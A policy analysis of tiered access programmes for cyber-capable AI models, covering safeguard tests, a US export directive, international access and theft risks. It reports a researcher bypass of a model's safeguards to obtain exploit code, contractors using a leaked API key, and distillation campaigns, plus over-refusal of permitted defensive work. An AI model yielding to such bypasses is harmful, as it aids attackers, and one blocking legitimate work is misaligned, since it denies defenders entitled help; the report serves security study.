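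A rule against stated malicious intent catches only criminals careless enough to reveal it, so Anthropic also monitors use. It requires participants to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control. Participants must also attest to security controls, which get stricter with each tier.

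Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition, which wasn't in the October version of the rules, gives participants a little protection. But Anthropic decides whether a participant has broken the policies, and it doesn't promise notice or a hearing.

Anthropic doesn't name the government agency it works with on the top tier, Specialized Access, or say whether that agency can veto an applicant. Members of the tier also haven't all gone through the same review. Existing Glasswing members move into it without new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic admitted them largely because of the harm an attack on them could cause, whereas a newcomer has to show that it tests critical systems and that the tier below is too restrictive. A software company that joined Glasswing in April may therefore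 face fewer blocks than a power company's red team that applied in October.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has made Trusted Access for Cyber part of Daybreak, its range of security products. In August, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes, it divided access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. Unlike Anthropic, it varies the models between tiers as well as the safeguards. OpenAI lists the differences model by model, and these were some of them at the end of November:

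| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
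| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue participant therefore gets fewer refusals only from older models. A verified hospital security team using GPT-6.2 Astra faces the same safeguards as everyone else. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

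OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within researchers' limits. News reports said the model would go first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI's terms confirm this. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but access to GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. In practice this is a third tier, and OpenAI's description of Daybreak doesn't explain how to qualify for it.

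The criteria for organisations are also loose. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor resembles Anthropic's damage test but doesn't include a number. OpenAI says it may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work, but it lists no certificates or accreditations that would be enough to qualify. It also gives no seat limits or target times for decisions.

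Individuals get clearer instructions. OpenAI said in November that they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, set up two secure ways of signing in, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. Applicants who meet these requirements can still be turned down. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few have access as an exception. In August, OpenAI had said that both tiers were open to approved individuals.

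### What Anthropic's test of its tiers measured

Anthropic tested the safeguards for its tiers on a benchmark made by the security firm Irregular. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that older benchmarks set isolated tasks and miss how the steps of a real attack depend on each other. The new benchmark measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards.

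On the public model, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of 50. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a no-safeguards baseline of 67.6%, which represents Specialized Access. No whole number of successes in 50 attempts gives 67.6%, so Anthropic must have calculated the baseline differently or from a different number of runs.

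The result is good evidence that the safeguards separate Defense Access from Red Team Access. It also suggests that Red Team safeguards don't reduce the model's performance on such attacks. Protection at that tier therefore comes almost entirely from choosing the right participants and monitoring them. The test doesn't measure how well Anthropic does either.

Defense Access is harder to judge. All the challenges are attacks, so Anthropic wants them blocked under it, but every attempt that got past the safeguards succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and an attacker with a stolen account can try more than 50 times. It would help to know whether the four successes came from one challenge, which would point to a specific gap, or from four different ones.

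A safeguard that blocked every request would have got a perfect score under Defense Access. A hospital needs to know how often the safeguards interrupt work that its tier permits, and an attack benchmark can't measure that. The test recorded no blocks under Red Team Access, although Anthropic says that it blocks ransomware and tests of safety systems at that tier. Either the challenges contained no such actions or the blocks failed, and in both cases the test doesn't distinguish Red Team Access from Specialized Access.

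Anthropic ran the test on its own model with its own settings. An outside tester who disguised attacks as permitted work and also submitted a lot of real defensive work would learn more about both kinds of error, allowing attacks and blocking legitimate work.

OpenAI's test of Daybreak found a similar divide. It measured how often models complete requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue approval makes almost no difference to someone who develops exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals. These figures measure whether a model responds, not whether an attack works, so they don't compare directly with Anthropic's.

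### Four applications

A regional hospital with a small IT department would have failed Glasswing's damage test in June but now qualifies for Defense Access. Anthropic's October announcement, reproduced in Spanish in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among the eligible operators. An administrator of the hospital's account submits one application with the hospital's registration details, a description of its security work and an attestation about login security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

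The hospital's difficulties begin after approval. If it bought Anthropic's Team plan, every user gets access, because only the more advanced plans let an administrator restrict access to certain staff. A hospital with no security staff could instead hire a security firm to use the model on its behalf, provided Anthropic has approved the firm's service. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar route, through which approved partners bring Daybreak models to their customers. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began providing on-site engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, but the programme begins with power, water, transport and government systems.

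A lone bug hunter, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, can apply to Anthropic as an individual. Anthropic counts this independent work as internal use, so the hunter doesn't need a second approval. A researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked one morning and approved the same afternoon, though this was under the earlier version of the programme, which had a single level of access.

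Individuals can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, which covers validating flaws, while developing exploits requires Red Team Access. A company that pays for bugs may want a working exploit before it accepts a serious report, and the model could block a bug hunter from developing one. OpenAI's rules have much the same effect, since an individual can apply only for Blue. Anthropic lets a testing firm qualify with a recent CVE credit in its own name and states no minimum size for the firm, so a hunter could meet the published evidence requirement by registering a company and reporting the next flaw through it. The company would still need Red Team security controls, and Anthropic could still refuse.

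A small testing firm with no CVE credit or accreditation has to provide more paperwork. It must have been registered as a business for at least a year, which excludes newer firms even if their testers are excellent. It also needs public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

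Once admitted, the firm still needs separate approval for each client service that uses the model, and client work is most of its business. The target for each approval is about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model and check the results, and customers may see only the finished work. If the firm starts before it has approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. Red Team reviews are already running past their two-week target, so a firm that plans to use the model on a job next month risks not having approval in time.

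Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, the top tier. A power company's red team must also show that it has authority to test such systems and specify what it can't do with Red Team Access. The sensible course is to get Red Team Access first, use it on the company's ordinary IT systems, and record what the safeguards block. The team can then include that record in its application for Specialized Access. Anthropic gives no target time for deciding on these applications, partly because it reviews each applicant with the US government.

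The team would also have to stay within its limit of 25 seats. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator of the organisation's account takes up a seat, and if the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Physical damage remains forbidden, so the team may show that an attacker could reach a substation's controls but can't have the model wreck the equipment.

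### How selection fails

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down may never learn why. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed possible reasons for rejection: the organisation's main business, difficulty in verifying it, the legal environment in which it operates, its customers and the tier it applied for. Firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers could expect more caution. The list was vague, but it gave rejected firms some idea of why they had been turned down. By early December it was no longer in the programme's rules. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but not to give reasons.

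Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Reapplying lets a firm add a certificate it forgot, which it can't do once it has submitted an application. But it doesn't help a firm that Anthropic has misjudged, because the firm doesn't know which judgement to dispute and Anthropic also makes the second decision. OpenAI tells participants to contact support if the safeguards block clearly defensive work, but its guidance doesn't describe a way to appeal if it refuses to admit an applicant.

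The cost or inconvenience will keep some defenders from applying at all. Neither company offers individual access on a free plan, so volunteer maintainers have to pay to protect software that others use for free. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, which adds a small expense and some trouble. Anthropic has tried to help maintainers in other ways, with a $35 million fund it announced in August and OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers ask for it. The scans suit maintainers who have no time to run a model themselves, but they leave Anthropic in control of the searching.

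Both companies acknowledge that approved participants may still have permitted work blocked. Neither gives a rate in its programme description, so applicants can't tell how often to expect this. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Outsiders could detect most of these failures if a developer regularly published a few figures:

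- applications, approvals and refusals at each tier, by type and size of applicant, with a broad reason for each refusal
- the typical wait for a decision, and how long the slowest tenth of applicants waited
- how many rejected applicants reapplied, how many of them got in, and whether a different person reviewed them
- how often safeguards blocked permitted work at each tier, based on a sample that an independent reviewer had checked
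- how many participants lost access, and for what kind of violation
- for Anthropic's top tier, how often the US government's view changed the outcome

Some of these disclosures could help attackers. A list of participants' names would show them which accounts are worth stealing, and a detailed explanation of why an application was refused could help a criminal write a better one. Publishing totals and broad reasons carries much less risk, and a developer could combine categories that contain only a handful of applicants.

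Refusal figures would still leave out organisations that never applied. A developer that admitted every hospital that applied would report no hospital refusals, even if only six hospitals had heard of the programme. To detect such gaps, outsiders would need to compare the number of hospitals, water companies and open-source projects in a programme with the number that exist.

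## Access across national borders

Most of the world's hospitals, water companies and open-source projects are outside the United States, but every launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing was American. Those partners' software is used worldwide, so a patch from Microsoft or Apple also protects users in other countries once they install it. But American participants are unlikely to search code that only a foreign organisation has, such as an Indian bank's payment system. Some shared software also has maintainers outside the United States. OpenBSD, the operating system in which Mythos Preview found a flaw in early 2026, is a Canadian project.

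### Whom Anthropic excluded and admitted

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in what it calls unsupported regions, which include China. Companies from those regions could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere, so since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded companies whose majority owners are in an unsupported region, wherever the companies operate.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that the White House at first opposed extending access to Mythos beyond the original group because of security risks. Anthropic says it worked with the government and others for several weeks before announcing the June 2 expansion of Glasswing into more than 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

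One of the new participants was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that the White House had the company's access revoked within days over alleged ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* adds that Anthropic complied right away and that SK Telecom denied the ties. Its parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in a Chinese state carrier until 2009. Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't cover these connections because it concerns who owns the applicant, not where the applicant's group invests or trades. A foreign firm can therefore satisfy Anthropic's published rule and still lose access because American officials apply a broader one.

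### The June 12 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing participants. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

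Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive did not affect the company's other models. Foreign participants who already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, and lost access only to a successor released three days earlier.

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access to routine defensive work. In its tests of other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to an American company would not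 cover.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's account to a House committee in July. He declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, which is part of the department, makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Unless Commerce publishes its evaluation, outsiders can't reconcile the two accounts.

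Worry about who would use Mythos 5 explains Commerce's restriction of that model better than a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and only a few vetted users. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post report, based on officials' accounts, that the government acted after finding a Korean telecom company on a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos 5.

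Nationality was a poor way to screen for either concern. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Cloud services register people by email address, and users can easily disguise their location.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

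Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal grounds Commerce gave in the letter. Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is a weak basis for a ban that covers citizens of every country, including allies.

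Before the letter became public, Lawfare found the probable legal basis at least plausible on its face. US export rules cover intangible technology, and they treat releasing it to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model remotely only sends prompts and receives answers, without seeing the model's code or parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this releases any technology. Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay replies that the rules already allow a similar risk, because giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable version isn't an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

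The US Commerce Department also doesn't seem to have power over remote access yet. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for the legal and factual basis for its controls, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler later said that letters imposing such controls don't need the interagency review that licences get. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted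 the controls a week later.

### How access returned

Access came back in stages, starting with US organisations. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Mayer Brown reports that he exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

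Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. This made the public model slightly less useful to defenders in every country.

Foreign participants still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to restore access for its other domestic and international partners, although export controls no longer required a licence for them. The government therefore still influenced who got the model after its legal order had ended. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

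A foreign organisation that joins one of these programmes should therefore plan for losing access to the model within hours. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to list every internal tool that calls a frontier model, directly or indirectly, and to be ready to block or reroute those calls. The firm also warns that companies need to check any replacement model against their security policies and their commitments to customers.

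### What other governments asked for and received

The European Union wanted Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Anthropic at first declined a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much access the American company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

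The export controls interrupted these talks. On September 10, five months after Glasswing began, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Bloomberg report *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) notes that the agency did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by then. ENISA can use the models to advise governments and test defences, but it doesn't maintain the browsers and operating systems that Europeans use. Its access helps fix such software only if it searches the code and reports what it finds.

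The European Commission doesn't want to negotiate access for every model release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes the Commission's plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

Britain had an early advantage because its AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. However, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. The lack of access also affects people outside Britain, since the institute published some of the few independent results on the original model.

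Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and India's software industry asked Anthropic to give its companies access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Nasscom, the industry's trade body, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients. In November, Data Ingenious, a Jaipur company that runs an email platform, announced that it had Mythos 5.2. It didn't say which of Anthropic's access tiers it was in or what it had done with the model. If the claim is right, a private Indian firm has a newer version than the one the EU's agency received in September.

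Some financial authorities worried more about the risks than about getting access. India's securities regulator, SEBI, set up a task force in May to study tools like Mythos, citing concerns about data confidentiality and unreliable outputs. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the BBC that the issue with Anthropic was an "unknown-unknown".

Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but the June order made no exception for it. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports on an interview in which Representative Trahan said the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from Five Eyes partners. She wants Australia to have priority access to the strongest American AI tools.

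### The argument about dependence

A month before the directive, Aybars Tuncdogan had named export controls among the risks of relying on foreign AI. His guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, starts from the claim that human experts can't replace these models, so defenders will need them just to keep up. A few foreign companies supply the best models, so Britain's access depends on those companies' prices, policies and safety rules, and on what their government allows.

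Tuncdogan is also concerned that a model would need the source code and plans of a weapons system or power grid to search it for flaws. The staff, security and future owners of the model's supplier would then become matters of British national security. A guarantee of permanent access would not solve this problem.

He doesn't think Britain can afford to build everything itself. He proposes using the best commercial models where the work isn't too sensitive, and British or open-source models where it is. A British-controlled platform would send each task to a suitable model and switch suppliers if one became unavailable. Organisations would also run the domestic tools alongside the commercial ones and share cleaned-up results, so the government could see which kinds of flaw the domestic tools miss.

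The June episode supports the case for being able to switch models. Other American models stayed available, so a platform like this could have moved most work to them within hours. Switching would help less if the US government restricted all the leading American models at once, because the remaining models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are weaker.

### Four ways to share access

Giving American organisations access first is quick, and it protects a lot of shared software because American companies make most of the leading operating systems and browsers. Foreign users also benefit when they install the patches. But code maintained in other countries has to wait, and a strict nationality rule disrupts even American teams, which is presumably why Lutnick exempted the partners' foreign employees. It also encourages allies to look elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*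 cites reports that Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does, and says that more than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for an end to the restrictions within a week.

An access agreement among allies would give foreign defenders a firmer guarantee than a company's invitation. The German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become crises. It argues that Washington can't impose credible controls without its allies, since Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI industry. However, the same software is used inside and outside any alliance. Priority for the Five Eyes, for example, would leave out India, South Korea and the entire EU. An agreement that covered only government agencies would also do little to protect shared software.

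Nasscom's argument leads to a better rule for this purpose, which is to admit anyone who maintains widely used code, wherever they are. Each of them can fix software used in many countries. The risk is that the model reaches more companies that American officials know little about, and SK Telecom's removal suggests the White House will block some of them. Anthropic can protect open-source projects without giving their maintainers access, because it can itself search the public code and report the flaws, as it did with OpenBSD. It can't do this for a company's private code unless the company hands it over.

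A country that uses a national model, or runs an open one on its own machines, keeps private code within its borders, and no foreign government can cut off its access. However, these models are weaker, and attackers can get an open-weight model on the same day as defenders. A weaker model can still help secure software that many countries share. If a French laboratory's model finds a flaw in Linux and the laboratory reports it, the patch protects American users as much as French ones.

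## Keeping the model and its findings from attackers

Each organisation that a developer gives access to, at home or abroad, is another target for attackers. They may want to use the model through someone else's account, obtain the model itself, or read its reports of unfixed flaws. A thief can obtain the model by copying its parameters, the numbers that training produced, or a rival developer can distil it by training another model on its answers.

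| What leaks | Who could gain | How fast | Can anyone reverse the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Criminals and spies who have nothing as good, and people who resell access | At once | Partly. The developer can close the account, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already found or written |
| The parameters | States and well-funded groups with the hardware to run the model | As soon as they have it running | No |
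| The model's behaviour, through distillation | Rival developers, then everyone who uses their models | After a round of training | No. The developer can only stop further collection |
| Reports of unfixed flaws | Anyone who can write an exploit or has a model that can | At once if the report includes an exploit | Yes, one flaw at a time, as users install patches |

Participants use a restricted model as an online service and never receive its parameters. Admitting more of them therefore raises the risk of misused accounts and leaked findings much more than it raises the risk of someone stealing the model.

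### The Mythos Preview access of April 2026

Members of a private Discord chat group reportedly began using Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this about two weeks later. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed where the model was using information leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration.

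At first Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. In an April 22 statement, reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about Anthropic's own report, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, the code that a program presents to use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and says that nobody reached the model's parameters or any customer data. This is probably the case that Bloomberg reported, since both accounts involve contractors, an outside vendor and the same month, though they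 differ on how the contractors got in.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outside tip rather than detecting the access itself. If the access was the Discord group's, a monitor that looks for attacks would have had little to flag. ETV Bharat reports that the group avoided security work so as not to attract attention, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says it built simple websites instead.

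The contractors also got in through Anthropic's suppliers rather than through a Glasswing participant, so perfect security at every participant would not have stopped them. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. During that time, a single setting turned off both the filters against biological misuse and the record of what those filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, a developer shouldn't let one setting disable both a safeguard and its log.

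David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that if a random online group could breach the model, China must already have done so.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

Criminals already sell stolen access to ordinary AI models. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant describe one group of criminals that breaks into companies and another that resells the companies' AI access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million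 dollars.

Thieves can use stolen credentials within minutes and keep using them for weeks. The security company Elastic studied 27 cases in which malware stole people's login details, and the thieves logged in after eight minutes on average, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

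Anthropic found no malicious use of its Mythos or Fable models in the cyber operations it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic detected. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that skilled members of criminal forums increasingly discuss open-weight models, which they can run without a provider checking their requests. A stolen account on a restricted model helps these criminals only to the extent that the model outperforms the best one they can download. In the first independent tests, the difference was large for complete exploits against well-protected software and small for much else.

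Insiders don't need to steal access because they already have an account, and they know which requests look normal. A good record doesn't guarantee good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they were also extorting.

If a security firm sold a product that let customers instruct a restricted model, it would in effect be giving accounts to people the model's developer has never vetted. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for such products. It does consider defensive products whose customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output, but only if the firm lets Anthropic retain the data.

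### Copying the model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, a White House memorandum accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. By then, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing information about such attempts.

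Anthropic made its largest accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, it put the total for May to July at over 151 million. These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter, according to Libertatea's *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude*.

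Press accounts differ on how the campaign relates to Mythos. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* says the letter alleged that the operators wanted some of Mythos Preview's advanced capabilities. Libertatea reports more cautiously that Anthropic described distillation as one way for China to reach that level sooner. Anthropic's September report supports Libertatea's account. It says the Alibaba campaign targeted the public models Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and that Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

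Restricting access has probably helped here, since someone who can't open thousands of fake accounts on a model can't easily collect millions of its answers. But it protects the model's abilities less than this suggests. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous cyber skills even when few of those answers concern security. The public Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a rival could collect Fable 5's reasoning about ordinary programming and use it to pass some of the cyber skills on to a model without Fable 5's filters.

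Anthropic tries to make the collected answers less useful for training other models. It shows users summaries of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens some of the main model's text between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts, and those models improved much less at coding and cyber tasks when the defences were on. Anthropic still calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

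Anthropic counts an attempt to copy a model as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the attacker's own model. A busy participant could generate that many in normal work, since Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone took about a thousand runs. A participant's stored transcripts are therefore worth stealing even after the participant has fixed every flaw they mention.

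### Stealing the parameters

Anthropic designed its current protections for the model's parameters to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't claim they would stop a sophisticated insider or a state with previously unknown exploits, and says no leading developer meets that standard. Anthropic's controls include approval by two people before anyone gets access, hardware security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave the system, according to ai.rud.is. The speed limits help because a large model's parameters make up a very big file. Anthropic withheld its reservations about six of the ten controls it lists, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

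The risk of theft may grow. Stricter identity checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a capable model without safeguards by other means, so theft becomes more attractive. Developers also keep adding computing sites, whose security varies.

### Protecting the unfixed flaws

A successful programme accumulates reports of unpatched flaws, which attackers could use. The Next Web reported that Glasswing participants and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws within a few months, faster than anyone could patch them. An attacker who obtains one of these reports doesn't need the model to find the flaw.

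Copies of the same report may also be in the participant's issue tracker, the developer's logs, an outside triage firm's files and a maintainer's email. Criminals look for such reports. Anthropic says one of the extortionists it investigated appeared to collect flaw reports submitted to reward programmes while planning attacks on specific companies.

A participant can limit the damage by keeping findings apart from its ordinary engineering records and showing each person only what they need. An engineer repairing a bank's login page needs the report on that page but not the other three hundred. Few people need the exploit once someone has confirmed the flaw, so the participant can store it separately and delete it after the repair.

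### Which control stops which route

| Control | What it helps to prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | Long use or resale of a stolen key | Misuse before the key expires |
| Phishing-resistant login | Theft of login details through fake login pages | Malware copies a session after the user logs in |
| Seat limits | Misuse by staff who don't need the model, and theft of their accounts | Someone with a seat misuses it |
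| Managed devices | Malware on users' computers | A supplier's computer is infected |
| Background checks | Admission of people with a known record | A trusted employee turns, or someone pressures them |
| Only finished work for customers | Use of the model by unvetted customers | The finished work itself leaks |
| Retained logs | Long misuse that nobody notices | The misuse looks like normal work |
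| Separate storage of findings | Loss of every unfixed flaw in one break-in | Copies leak from email or from a vendor |
| Need-to-know rules | Wide access through one insider or stolen account | One of the few people who see everything leaks it |

Anthropic's rules for Defense Access, its lowest tier, have so far allowed API keys that last up to seven days. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment has three and a half days to use it on average, which is more than enough for someone who can make half a million calls in eight hours. But the limit would have cut the extortionist's three weeks to one at most. From December 15, the tier will no longer allow these keys, and customers' systems will have to prove their identity each time to get a temporary credential. On Anthropic's developer platform, the two higher tiers already require organisations to turn keys off.

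Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login from the same date. A physical security key, for example, works only with the real website, so an attacker can't log in with what a fake page captures. But The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) warns that malware on an infected computer can steal the proof that someone has already logged in, which a thief can then reuse. Only Specialized Access, the top tier, requires managed devices with malware protection. Red Team Access requires devices that the organisation controls, and Defense Access requires neither. This is defensible as long as the safeguards at the lowest tier keep blocking most attacks, as they did in Anthropic's test.

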